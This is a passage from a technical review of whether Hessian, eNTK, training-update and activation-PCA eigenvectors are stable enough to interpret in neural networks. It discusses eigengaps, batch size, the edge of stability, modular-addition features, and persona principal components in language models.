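Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divide the change in the subspace by the change in the parameters:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

The numerator is the root-mean-square sine of the principal angles. For an overlap of 0.99, it is 0.1, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 6 degrees. The instability is then 1 if the parameters moved by 0.1 between the checkpoints, and 0.01 if they moved by 10. The measure can also fail by making very different subspaces look stable, because the numerator never exceeds 1. For example, two perpendicular subspaces from checkpoints 100 units apart have an instability of 0.01. For this reason, Liao and Kyrillidis call a subspace stable only if its overlap is near 1 and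 its instability is low.

They trained three networks, four times each, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate. One was a small fully connected network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The other two were convolutional networks trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. One of these had two convolutional layers, and the other had three and used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch. They compared checkpoints separated by one to three passes through the data, for subspaces of K = 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions.

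In the digit network and the two-layer convolutional network, the overlap was nearly perfect for every K except K = 5 in the convolutional one, but the instability was consistently low only for K = 9, which is C − 1. The eigengap explains this. A cut after the fifth eigenvector splits the outliers, so a rotation among them can move directions across the cut. A cut after the tenth or later includes bulk directions, whose eigenvalues are close to those of the directions left out.

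In the network with batch normalisation, the top subspace did not stabilise, even though the overlap between successive checkpoints stayed close to 1. Overlap alone would therefore not have revealed the failure. The Hessian's outliers were not clearly separated from its bulk, and the span of the class averages had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the top nine Hessian directions. Perturbation theory would lead one to expect a missing gap when the subspace is unstable, but the experiment does not show what removed the gap. Besides batch normalisation, this network had an extra convolutional layer and was trained for half as long as the other convolutional network. Batch normalisation alone probably does not remove the gap, since Vigna and Bontemps used ResNet-50, which also has it, and their Hessian had clear outliers.

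Liao and Kyrillidis also prove a bound on how fast the span of the class averages can turn. They assume gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move with velocity −g. The average gradient of class c then changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian for that class alone. Only the part of this change that points out of the span can tilt it. If P is the projector onto the span, P changes at a rate of at most

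(2/s) √[(C − 1)‖(I − P)Hg‖² + sum over C − 1 classes of ‖(I − P)H_c g‖²]

where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are C − 1 of the vectors g_c − g. The span turns slowly if there is little curvature outside it, which makes the terms under the root small, and if the class averages are far from linearly dependent, which makes s large. In the two networks that stabilised, s was much larger than the other quantities. This supports the explanation, although these networks took finite steps on small batches.

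Top eigenvectors that change little between neighbouring checkpoints can still change a lot between the beginning and end of training. Forty rotations of 6 degrees would add up to about 38 degrees if their directions were unrelated, and could reach 90 degrees if they all went the same way. A researcher who wants to use directions from an early checkpoint to interpret a late one should measure the overlap between those two checkpoints directly.

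### How much do the eigenvectors depend on the batch?

A subspace can be stable during training even if each estimate of it is poor, for example if the researcher reuses the same small batch at every checkpoint. Vigna and Bontemps tested the effect of batch size on their ResNet-50, which sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They computed the top nine eigenvectors from 64, 128 and 256 images and compared each set with the nine from 512 images.

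| Images | Mean cosine, matched | Mean cosine, same rank | Mean principal angle | Largest principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.518 | 0.287 | 34.7° | 76.9° |
| 128 | 0.635 | 0.533 | 24.2° | 58.9° |
| 256 | 0.803 | 0.770 | 14.3° | 44.4° |

The same-rank cosine compares the first eigenvector with the first in the reference set, the second with the second, and so on. The matched cosine pairs each eigenvector with a similar one from the reference set, so a swap in rank doesn't lower it.

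All these cosines are far above chance, since two random directions among 23.6 million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. But they are low for naming single eigenvectors, since a matched cosine of 0.635 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees and one of 0.803 to about 37 degrees. Vigna and Bontemps attribute the difference between the two kinds of cosine to nearly equal eigenvalues swapping order. Swapping explains much of the disagreement at 64 images but very little at 256, where matching raises the mean only from 0.770 to 0.803. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from mixing.

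Most of the mixing is within the subspace. At 256 images, the principal angles have a mean of 14.3 degrees and a maximum of 44.4, which implies a subspace overlap between about 0.84 and 0.92. A typical eigenvector therefore has about two thirds of its squared length along its match, about a fifth along the other eight reference eigenvectors, and roughly a tenth outside the subspace. Vigna and Bontemps reasonably conclude that only the subspace is meaningful when eigenvalues are close.

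The true errors are probably larger than these figures, because each smaller set of images is contained in the larger ones. If the images are independent, the error in a Hessian from n images has variance proportional to 1/n, but its difference from the 512-image Hessian has variance proportional to only 1/n − 1/512, because the two share n images. At n = 256, the second variance is half the first. Small angles are roughly proportional to the error, so the 256-image subspace would be about 20 degrees from the subspace for unlimited data, instead of 14.3. The 128-image subspace would be about 28 degrees away instead of 24.2, and the 512-image subspace about 14.

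The measured angles fit this account. Doubling a batch from 128 to 256 independent images should divide the angle by √2, or 1.41. With nested sets and a 512-image reference, the factor should be √3, or 1.73. The measured ratio is 24.2/14.3 = 1.69.

The choice of nine directions is another weakness. It follows from the C − 1 rule, but the computed spectrum shows no clear gap after the ninth eigenvalue. With 512 images, the sixth to ninth eigenvalues are 95.7, 75.0, 58.4 and 42.9, and no tenth is listed. In the run with a top eigenvalue of 828.6, the eighth was 20.5 and the ninth about 0, so any gap came after the eighth. Vigna and Bontemps call the ninth direction borderline in that run. Ten Lanczos steps may also be too few for the ninth vector to converge. At 256 images, the largest principal angle was 44.4 degrees for nine directions, 23.7 for the top six, and 35.5 for the top three, which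 Vigna and Bontemps describe as the most stable. With only one series of nested sets, these differences could easily be chance.

Davis–Kahan guarantees that the fourth eigenvector, which contrasts cats with dogs, turns by less than 30 degrees only if the perturbation is at most 16.8. The top eigenvalue was 639.9 with 128 images and 522.0 with 512. If the computed eigenvalues are accurate, Weyl's inequality implies that the two Hessians differ by at least about 118 in operator norm. Part of this difference may be a harmless change of scale. But even if we rescale the 128-image Hessian to match the other as well as possible, at least one of the first and fourth eigenvalues still differs by about 46 or more, well above the 16.8 allowed, so the guarantee does not apply. The contrast between cats and dogs may still be real, and it also appears along other eigenvectors, but there is little reason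 to think that it belongs to the fourth in particular.

On CIFAR-10, Vigna and Bontemps's method for rebalancing the classes does not need the individual eigenvectors to be stable. They look for the best combined move within the subspace the eigenvectors span, subject to a limit on its length. Rotating the axes within that subspace changes the move's coefficients but not its length or its predicted effect on each class. On ISIC-2019, a medical dataset of skin lesions, they instead limit the move along each eigenvector separately, with tighter limits where the curvature is higher. That version depends on the axes, so it could give a different result if two eigenvectors mixed.

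### Why training can make top eigenvalues equal

Close eigenvalues can come from gradient descent as well as from similar classes or noise. For a one-dimensional loss ½Sx² with curvature S, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and a curvature of 210 makes the oscillation grow by 10% per step.

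Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe what happens in a neural network. They study full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The top Hessian eigenvalue S tends to rise during training until it crosses 2/η, and the parameters start to oscillate along the top eigenvector u. At a displacement x from the middle of the oscillation, the gradient is approximately

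∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term drives the oscillation and averages to zero over time, but the last term doesn't average out because x² is never negative. The last term points towards higher curvature, so a step against the gradient lowers S. As the oscillations grow, they push the curvature down until it falls below 2/η, and then they die away. The curvature can then rise again, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

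The same feedback acts on the second eigenvalue when it reaches 2/η, then on the third. In an image Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900 and the second at around step 3,600. Training then held both near 200, and at a later stage there were three eigenvalues near that value.

The eigenvalues fluctuate around the threshold, so at any one step they usually differ slightly and a solver will return definite eigenvectors. But a few steps later, or on a slightly different sample, the eigenvalues may be in another order or their eigenvectors may have mixed. Cohen and colleagues state that the eigenvectors at the threshold are not individually identifiable, and that one should think of gradient descent as oscillating within the subspace they span. More data would not help, because the eigenvalues of the full-data Hessian are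 nearly equal.

Cohen and colleagues therefore use the whole subspace. Their central flow describes the path of the parameters w after averaging out the oscillations:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½∇⟨H(w), Ω⟩]

Here Ω is the covariance matrix of the oscillations, and ⟨H, Ω⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Three conditions determine Ω. It has no negative eigenvalues, like any covariance matrix; it is zero outside the subspace in which the Hessian's eigenvalue is 2/η; and it keeps every Hessian eigenvalue from rising past 2/η. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then Ω = UXUᵀ for some small symmetric matrix X. Rotating the columns of U within the subspace changes X but not Ω, so the flow does not depend on which eigenvectors the solver returned.

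The parameters can oscillate more widely in some directions of the subspace than in others, so Ω may have preferred axes. In the image Transformer, Cohen and colleagues' predictions of the variance along each eigenvector of Ω closely matched the measured variances. A researcher who needs axes within the subspace could use these eigenvectors, provided that Ω's eigenvalues are well separated. These axes would describe how the parameters oscillate, which the Hessian alone does not determine.

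Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, but it predicted the long-run training path of several architectures well. It is less accurate at large learning rates, and its errors accumulate more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a loss of the form g + εh, where g forms a valley and εh is a gentle slope along its floor. As ε shrinks, gradient descent on this loss approaches the same flow, including when several eigenvalues are at the threshold 2/η. Berthier's derivation is also not rigorous, and it assumes that the limiting path never reaches a point where an eigenvalue exceeds this threshold.

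At the edge of stability, some top eigenvectors can still be well defined. If three of nine outlier eigenvalues have reached 2/η, those three form one group, and the other six may still have usable gaps. The group grows during training, so a top eigenvector that was well defined at step 3,000 may not be at step 4,000. A researcher can check for this by comparing the top eigenvalues with 2/η. The ResNet-50's top eigenvalues do not cluster around one value. Other researchers have reported similar dynamics in small-batch training, but the equality at 2/η is a result about full-batch gradient descent.

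### Interpretations that use the Hessian

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) use Hessian eigenvectors to find skills that a model acquires at particular moments. They mainly test this on a Transformer with about 9 million parameters that learns to add three-digit numbers. At each of 50 checkpoints, they estimate the Hessian from 1,250 examples, remove the directions they have already collected, and take the top eigenvector of what remains. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over training, because the sharpest directions often reflect oscillation instead of learning. They then calculate how much movement along each direction changed each token's loss, and cluster tokens with similar curves.

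When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered tokens using the Hessian method, 97.3% of the tokens in the purest cluster required carrying a digit, compared with about 51% when they clustered on the ordinary loss. Random perpendicular directions gave a cluster that was 90.2% pure, though it contained a smaller share of all the carrying tokens. The Hessian method with the checkpoints in shuffled order gave 85.6%. So the carrying skill is not tied to particular Hessian eigenvectors, which makes the finding more robust but weakens any claim that one eigenvector represents carrying.

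A second measure depends more on the Hessian. It is the share of clusters whose curves change sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. This share was 35.5% for the Hessian directions, 30.4% with shuffled checkpoints and 3.1% for random directions. Shuffling changes the directions because each new one must be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The small drop after shuffling suggests that the late changes depend more on a broad subspace of high curvature than on its exact axes.

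This comparison is useful evidence, but Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report eigengaps or repeat the analysis with the Hessian computed on a different sample. Taking only one eigenvector per checkpoint is risky if the top two eigenvalues are close, although later checkpoints may pick up a direction that an earlier one missed. In a larger language model trained on Wikipedia, they examined 26 directions and could give a simple grammatical label to at least one cluster in 22 of them. They compared against random directions only in the arithmetic model, so it is hard to know how many such labels they would have found with random directions in the language model.

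Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study a different Hessian, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to a steering vector added to the activations, so it has only 3,584 or 4,096 rows. The loss is the negative log probability of a target first token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They average this Hessian over 12 prompts, compute the 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and remove the steering vector's component in their span.

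Azizi and colleagues remove the whole 15-dimensional subspace, so rotations inside it have no effect, but the subspace itself could still be unstable. Its stability depends on the gap between the fifteenth and sixteenth eigenvalues. They report that the absolute eigenvalue falls by a factor of 1.7 to 12 from the first direction to the sixteenth, which doesn't establish the size of that gap. With only 12 prompts, the subspace could also depend on which prompts were chosen. If each prompt contributes one or two strong directions, 12 are enough to fill a 15-dimensional subspace, and another 12 might produce a different one.

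The best evidence that the subspace isn't just a product of those 12 prompts is that it affects behaviour on other prompts. Azizi and colleagues steered three language models using only the part of the steering vector inside the subspace, and tested it on 100 separate prompts per task. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, this part pushed behaviour the wrong way more than half the time on average, with rates from 53%, which is close to chance, to 100%. Removing this part from the steering vector improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions they tested. These results support using the subspace for steering, but they don't show that other prompts would produce the same 15 individual eigenvectors.

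Azizi and colleagues also checked how the decomposition depends on the target token. A version of the loss that used several tokens had a cosine of 0.61 with the single-token version, and they describe this result as robust. This cosine is far above chance in about 4,000 dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees. Measuring the overlap between subspaces from two disjoint sets of prompts would test sampling error more directly. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.004.

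### What spectra of large language models can show

Granziol and Juarev found that the Hessian spectrum of a language model with 160 million parameters hardly changed when they used more data. The spectrum of a related model with 1.4 billion parameters also stayed fairly consistent when they varied the step size in their numerical derivatives from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Both results are encouraging for research that uses the eigenvalues or their overall density.

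They also give indirect evidence that the outliers are stable as a group. Noise spread over many directions would widen the bulk, and adding data would then narrow it. If the bulk hardly changes as data is added, this noise is probably small, and outliers far above the bulk should span a fairly stable subspace. But the outliers can still mix with one another. If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 1 apart, rotating them into each other by 20 degrees would change their measured curvatures by only about 0.12, which would be hard to see in a plot of the spectrum.

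It is also unclear how many directions belong in the subspace. For a ten-class image classifier, the C − 1 rule gives nine. A language model that predicts the next token has one class per vocabulary token, often tens of thousands, and even storing that many eigenvectors would be impractical. Vigna and Bontemps had memory problems with only the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They had to compute the eigenvectors in stages and reached 45 of the expected 99. When the number of outliers is unknown, a researcher would have to find a gap in the spectrum and check that the subspace above it is reproducible.

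Researchers can save memory by treating each layer separately, as if the Hessian had no entries linking parameters in different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, with and without those entries. The two products for a layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.31 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.004 in a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code. Even if the top eigenvectors of a single layer's Hessian are reproducible, they may not resemble that layer's part of the full Hessian's eigenvectors.

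## Do eigenvectors of gradient kernels match what a network has learned?

In small networks that learn modular addition, whole groups of eNTK eigenvectors closely match known features, although one of these groups exists before training. In a language model, single eigenvectors predict grammatical labels slightly better than principal components do, but it is unclear whether a new sample of text would give the same eigenvectors.

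### One Jacobian, two matrices

Choose one output of the network and write its gradient on each of N inputs as a row of a table J, with one column per parameter. This table is the Jacobian. The eNTK is JJᵀ, which has one row per input, while JᵀJ has one row per parameter. If u is a unit eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ > 0, then

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu)

so w = Jᵀu/√λ is a unit eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. In the other direction, u = Jw/√λ. The entry of u for an input x is therefore ∇f(x)·w/√λ, which measures how much a small step along w would change the output on x. These scores are what makes u a candidate feature.

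For squared error, JᵀJ is, up to a constant, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which leaves out second derivatives of the outputs. For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton part is the Fisher matrix, which weights the gradients by the predicted probabilities, so its eigenvectors correspond only roughly to those of the plain eNTK, JJᵀ. JJᵀ and JᵀJ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If two parameter directions have nearly equal eigenvalues, the corresponding kernel eigenvectors do too, so switching to the kernel doesn't make them more stable.

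Researchers in deep learning theory use this kernel to define a feature, whereas interpretability researchers use the word to mean a concept people can recognise. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the kernel definition as precise but hard to interpret. The order of learning links the two definitions. With squared error and a kernel that stays fixed during training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network fits the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first. The kernel stays fixed only in an idealised limit of very wide networks. Lin instead uses the kernel from the end of training, conjecturing that regression with it approximates the trained network. The conjecture holds in some tested cases, but researchers don't know in general when it does.

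Even where it holds, a large eigenvalue does not make an eigenvector important. On the training inputs, kernel regression gives

f = sum over k of (uₖᵀy) uₖ

where y is the list of targets. The eigenvalues cancel, so the contribution of uₖ depends on how well it matches the targets.

A network can also learn something early because it is common in the data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work this out for a linear network whose inputs form clusters. If the cluster means μₖ are perpendicular and cluster k holds a share πₖ of the data, its eigenvalue is

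s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

where s is the average variance within clusters. Every direction perpendicular to all the means has the same eigenvalue, s. Two clusters with equal shares and equally long means are degenerate as well, and adding examples to one of them opens a gap. In a dataset where 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, the top features of a small convolutional network focused on the background. An earlier analysis of image classifiers by Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that features from the top eigenvectors tend to survive adversarial changes to the image. The two results are compatible, since a background can be a robust cue and still be the wrong one.

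### Two blocks in modular addition

The cleanest test of the eNTK uses a task whose solution researchers already know. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, using 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The network grokked, meaning that its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from 0 to 100% long after it had learned the training pairs, at around epoch 90. Andrey Gromov had worked out in 2023 that such networks build the answer from waves, cos(2πka/29) and sin(2πka/29), with frequencies k from 1 to 14. There are 28 of these waves in a, and 28 each in b, a + b and a − b.

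After training, the eigenvalues of the kernel, averaged over the 29 outputs, form two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors spanning a block, and let the columns of F do the same for one family of 28 waves. The score

‖UᵀF‖²

with the Frobenius norm, is 28 if the block contains the whole family. A random 56-dimensional subspace keeps on average 56/841 of the squared length of each column of F, so the chance level is 56 × 28/841, or about 1.86.

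One block scored 27.54 with the waves in a single input, and the other scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random controls scored about 1.8. The family of single-input waves typically lies about 7 degrees outside its block, and the family of a + b waves about 13 degrees outside its own.

These scores describe whole blocks, because rotating the eigenvectors within a block leaves ‖UᵀF‖² unchanged. Lin explains in *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK*, a plain-language account of the work, that the eigenvectors line up with individual waves only after a rotation within each block, chosen from the symmetries of the dataset. The sharp drops justify the block boundaries, but not any particular axes within the blocks. The block sizes also matched the predictions for other moduli, with 36 for modulus 19, 44 for 23 and 60 for 31.

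The block scores alone cannot show that the network uses waves, though its weights confirm that it does. The 28 waves in the input a span every function of a that averages to zero, including the indicator for "a equals 3" minus its average. A score of 27.54 therefore shows that the block contains nearly all functions of one input, and the score would be the same if the network had used 29 separate indicators instead. The other block's score of 26.53 shows that it contains nearly every function of the correct answer.

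The single-input block is also present before training. Lin traces it to a factor in the kernel that counts how many of the two numbers a pair of inputs share (0, 1 or 2). In a very wide network with random weights, the hidden layer's part of the kernel is proportional to the square of this count. The eigenvalues of that part are proportional to 60 for the constant function, 31 for each of the 56 functions of a or b alone, and 2 for each of the other 784. The block therefore has a large gap below it and no gaps within it, and it reflects how the inputs are encoded.

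The block for a + b and a − b is better evidence of learning, because the drop after it appears only when the network groks. The block's eigenvectors align with the waves more gradually, and do so fastest near the start of grokking.

### Frequencies that change with the seed

Lin's one-layer Transformers each used only a few of the 14 frequencies, so here the scores can distinguish waves from other functions of the answer. With n frequencies there are 2n waves in a + b, and the best possible score is 2n. Lin compared them with the top 2n + 1 eigenvectors of the kernel for the unembedding, the last weight matrix, which turns activations into outputs. In the main run, which had two frequencies, the score was 3.97 out of 4. Four more seeds gave these results:

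| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Score with a + b waves | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 0.26 |

Across the four networks, the score falls with accuracy, from 98% to 55% of the maximum. Four networks is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the eigenvectors reflect how well each network has learned the wave solution.

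Kernel eigenvectors have one entry per input, so researchers can compare them directly between separately trained networks. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular over all 841 inputs. If two networks each used two of the 14 frequencies, picked at random, they would share none 73% of the time, and their subspaces of a + b waves would then have an overlap of exactly 0. Each subspace could still be well determined within its own network. A claim about one frequency therefore applies to one trained network, but the broader claim that the network uses a few waves in a + b can hold for all of them.

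### Grammatical labels in a language model

Language models have no known list of features, so Lin had to choose labels in advance. Lin used Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model with 18 layers, and 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. An automatic tagger labelled the predicted next word with one of eight parts of speech and with any of six finer labels that applied, such as "plural" or "past tense".

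In each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of a kernel restricted to the output weight matrix of the feed-forward block, which gave 450 candidates for each of the 14 labels. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations, also 450 candidates. For each label, Lin picked the best candidate on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the label scores higher than a random one without it. Testing on separate passages matters because the best of 450 meaningless candidates can look good on the passages used to choose it, but would average only 0.5 on the others.

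The chosen eigenvectors scored between 0.76 and 0.9995, higher than the principal components on 13 of the 14 labels. The median margin was about 0.03, which is roughly the standard error of one such score when about 64 test passages carry the label, so no single comparison is convincing. But the eigenvectors also scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons on three new draws of passages, so the small advantage is probably real.

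This is good evidence that the kernel contains grammatical information, but it doesn't establish that the individual eigenvectors are stable. Lin reports no eigenvalues or gaps for Gemma. The eigenvectors were computed from all 1,024 passages, including the test half, so the test checks whether an eigenvector's match to a label carries over to other passages, not whether the eigenvector would reappear in a new sample. The new draws come closer to checking that, but Lin compares only the scores. The best layer usually changed between draws, and stayed the same in all four only for proper nouns and past tense. This may be harmless, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. Still, the results give more support to the claim that one of the top eigenvectors in the later layers predicts nouns than to any claim about which one it is.

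Picking the best single eigenvector also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. If the information about nouns lies in the span of two near-degenerate eigenvectors, rotating them by 45 degrees within that span can spread it over both and lower the best score. A regression on all 25 scores would not have this problem. Running both tests would show whether the kernel finds a better subspace than PCA or only better axes.

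The labels given to the eigenvectors are also uncertain. Of the 20 passages Lin lists as scoring highest on a "noun" eigenvector, 19 end just after "the", "her" or a possessive such as "the bunny's", so "after a determiner or possessive" would fit the list about as well as "noun". Lin acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and did not test whether changing the model along these directions changes its output.

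### Which kernel?

A network with C outputs has a kernel value for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs, and an analyst has to reduce this to an ordinary matrix. One can keep a single output, average over outputs, or flatten everything into a matrix with NC rows. The choice can create or remove ties between eigenvalues. For the unembedding, Lin shows that

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = r(x) · r(x′) if i = j, and 0 otherwise

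where r(x) is the activation just before the unembedding. With one output, this matrix gives the same scores as PCA without centring. Flattened, it contains C identical blocks, so every eigenvalue occurs at least C times. Gemma has 262,144 outputs.

For the feed-forward output matrix of a one-layer Transformer, the flattened kernel is a product of one factor for outputs and one for inputs, and its eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. If one factor has eigenvalues 3 and 2 and the other has 6 and 4, the kernel's eigenvalues are 18, 12, 12 and 8, so it has a repeated eigenvalue even though neither factor does.

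The input factor here consists of inner products between the activations that enter the matrix. In deeper models, the other factor also depends on the inputs, because it measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to the matrix's output. An eNTK for one layer is therefore close to PCA on that layer's input, reweighted by its effect on the model's output. In the Gemma experiment, the baseline used the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds, while the kernel used the hidden activations of the feed-forward block. Some of the kernel's advantage might come from that difference, so PCA on the hidden activations would be a closer comparison.

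The choice of layer matters because the full kernel is the sum of the layers' kernels, and a layer with large gradients can dominate it. In the modular-addition network, the single-input block comes from the hidden layer's weights, while the block for a + b and a − b is clearest when both layers are included.

The scaling of the gradients can determine which features appear among the top eigenvectors. An earlier version of Lin's paper studied a toy autoencoder with 50 known features, each 20% less important in the loss than the one before. Lin multiplied the gradient for each feature by its importance raised to the power β/2. With β = 1, the top eigenvectors matched only the more important features. With β around 0.3, they matched nearly all 50, one to one. The rescaling factors in the kernel span a range of about 56,000 to 1 when β = 1 and 27 to 1 when β = 0.3, so the gaps between eigenvalues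 change too. Lin could see which β worked best because the features were known, but an analyst studying a language model wouldn't have known features to compare against.

### Gaps between successive updates

Some 2026 papers apply perturbation theory to the path a network takes during training. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) forms a matrix whose rows are the most recent parameter changes, usually the last 10, and computes its singular values and the corresponding directions in parameter space. Xu argues that even the smallest of these singular values is well above the noise, so the gap that matters lies within the signal, between strong and weaker directions. When this gap closes, the leading subspace should become unstable and learning should stall. The Davis–Kahan theorem applies to such a gap because it holds whether the eigenvalues below the gap come from noise or from a weaker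 signal.

The evidence that noise is negligible is weak, because updates made of pure noise would also exceed Xu's threshold. The threshold is ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4), where p is the number of parameters and ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each. The smallest singular values were 8 to 63 times the threshold, but pure noise would produce singular values near ν√p, which is about 65 times the threshold for the two models tested.

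The stability bound is also not valid for the directions, because it divides the change in XXᵀ by the gap. XXᵀ contains only the inner products between updates, which can stay the same while the directions move. Suppose the window holds two updates of length 1, with an inner product of 0.5 between neighbouring updates and 0.25 between updates two steps apart. Moving the window forward by one update leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so the bound is zero, but the leading direction turns by 41 degrees. A valid bound on the directions would use the change in XᵀX.

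Xu reports average stability coefficients of 0.82 above the gap, 0.23 at the gap and about 0 below it. But these come from the same formula, so their order largely reflects the sizes of the gaps. One experiment instead compares directions from the two halves of a window. The resulting coefficients helped predict which directions reduced the loss when the window length W was 30 or 40, but made the predictions worse when W was 10 or 20, and Xu considers the coefficients at these shorter lengths to be noise. The measurements of gaps during grokking used windows of 10 or fewer updates, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) used only five for the language task SCAN.

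The link with grokking has better support. The gap σ₂² − σ₃² fell sharply in all 24 networks that grokked and in only one of 24 controls. However, the grokking networks had weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the controls did not. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) adds six networks that had weight decay but never generalised on the operations they were trained on. Only one showed a comparable fall. The average decline was 1.5-fold in these six and 40-fold in the study's 12 grokking runs.

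A 40-fold fall in this gap doesn't show that the subspace became unstable, because the gap would fall by the same factor if every update shrank to about a sixth of its length and no direction changed. A large gap also doesn't indicate generalisation, since *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that networks that only memorised had the more concentrated update spectra.

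## Which principal components of activations can be given a meaning?

An analyst can often interpret the first principal component (PC1) if its eigenvalue is much larger than the second and the analyst knows which inputs produced the activations. Later components are harder to interpret. In the best-studied case, a map of the characters that language models can play, PC1 is nearly the same across three models, but later components are less and less similar.

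### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge model separated the responses in which the tested model fully played the role from those in which it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for the two kinds of response, and dropped averages based on too few responses. This produced 448 vectors for Gemma 2 27B, 463 for Qwen 3 32B and 377 for Llama 3.3 70B. They then subtracted the mean from each model's set of vectors and ran PCA.

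To compare the models, they computed the cosine between each role vector and a component, called the role's loading, and correlated the loadings across models. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "bitter". Each trait vector is the difference between responses that show the trait and responses that suppress it.

| Component | Roles, Qwen and Llama | Roles, Gemma and the others | Traits, Qwen and Llama | Traits, Gemma and the others |
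|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | near 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

There is good evidence for naming the roles' PC1 "similarity to the Assistant". Lu and colleagues projected the model's default activation onto the top ten components. It fell 3% of the roles' range from the edge on PC1, but at least 27% from either edge on the other nine. PC2 seems to run from collective characters (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, procrastinator) in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic in Gemma. Lu and colleagues put a question mark after all three of their names for PC3.

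### Do small eigengaps explain the decline?

Later eigenvalues usually lie closer together, so small gaps are an obvious possible reason the models' later components differ. Lu and colleagues show the variance of each component only in a plot, so we can't tell from the published figures whether this is right. They report that reaching 70% of the variance takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If closely spaced eigenvalues were the main cause, we would expect Llama's PC2 to differ from the other two, because Llama's variance is the most spread out. Instead, Qwen and Llama agree on PC2 and Gemma differs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the counts depend heavily on the many small components and little on the gap after PC2.

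The trait results suggest the opposite. Trait variance is more concentrated, with 4, 4 and 7 components explaining 70% of it, and the models agree much better on PC3. But a trait vector is the difference between two sets of responses. Subtracting removes whatever the two sets share, which could also improve the agreement.

Two other studies of averaged vectors report the shares of variance, so the sampling formula for principal components applies directly. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the first three components of 171 emotion vectors explain 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. If the 171 emotions were random draws from a larger population, PC1 and PC2 would typically mix by about 6 degrees, and PC2 and PC3 by about 28 degrees. Calling PC1 "valence" is therefore much safer than calling PC2 "arousal". In the study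 that this work replicates, arousal was a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied with the layer.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports better-separated eigenvalues. For 385 personality traits, PC1 explains 37% of the variance, PC2 22% and PC3 less than 10%. By the same formula, PC1 and PC2 would mix by only about 6 degrees, and PC2 and PC3 by less than 4. The names given to PC1 and PC2, intellectual competence and interpersonal warmth, also match two dimensions psychologists found in human judgments in 1968.

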